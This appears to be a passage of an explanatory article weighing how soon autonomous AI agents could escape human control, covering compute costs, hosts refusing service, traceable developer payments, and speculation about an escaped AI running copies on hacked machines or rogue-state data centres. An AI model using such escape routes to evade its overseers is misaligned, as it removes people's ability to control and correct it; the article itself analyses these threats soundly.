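The strongest reason to doubt that such agents will escape control soon is that they run on physical computers that somebody owns. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about a terabyte of fast memory, and therefore a cluster of expensive chips. If eight chips were enough, renting them at $3 an hour each would cost about $4,000 a week, or 20 times what the blogging agent earned.

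An agent can avoid most of that bill by paying a company for each answer from a hosted model, but the company can then refuse to serve it. Smaller open models make independence less expensive. One that runs on a single chip would cost about $500 a week at the same rate, and an agent might earn that much if it were good at its work.

Owners of computers can also refuse to host an agent, even if it can pay. Cloud companies already close accounts that send spam or attack other systems, and many check who their customers are. Qu and colleagues point out that some services accept cryptocurrency, so customers don't need a bank account. But these services are still businesses with staff and equipment, and a court or government may be able to act against them.

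Most agents also have an identifiable operator. Qu and colleagues compare arrangements in which an agent's copies keep all their earnings, share a wallet with the developer, or pay the developer part of any surplus. They expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because developers have more reason to build them. Investigators could trace those payments, and a developer who controls a shared wallet could cut off the copies' funds by emptying it. These options help little if the developer lives somewhere the police cannot reach, or has lost interest in an agent that keeps its own money.

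An agent that broke into other people's computers would not need money or a willing host. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest on the If Anyone Builds It website that an escaped AI might run smaller copies of itself on hacked machines, or move to a rogue state's data centre. This is speculation about systems more capable than present ones, but criminals have long run ordinary software on hacked machines. In January 2021, police in several countries seized the servers behind Emotet, a network of infected computers, and by November criminals had it working again. A capable enough agent might do that rebuilding without human help. But it would need hacked machines powerful enough to run its model, and most of those are in data centres whose owners have good reason to watch for unauthorised use of their chips.
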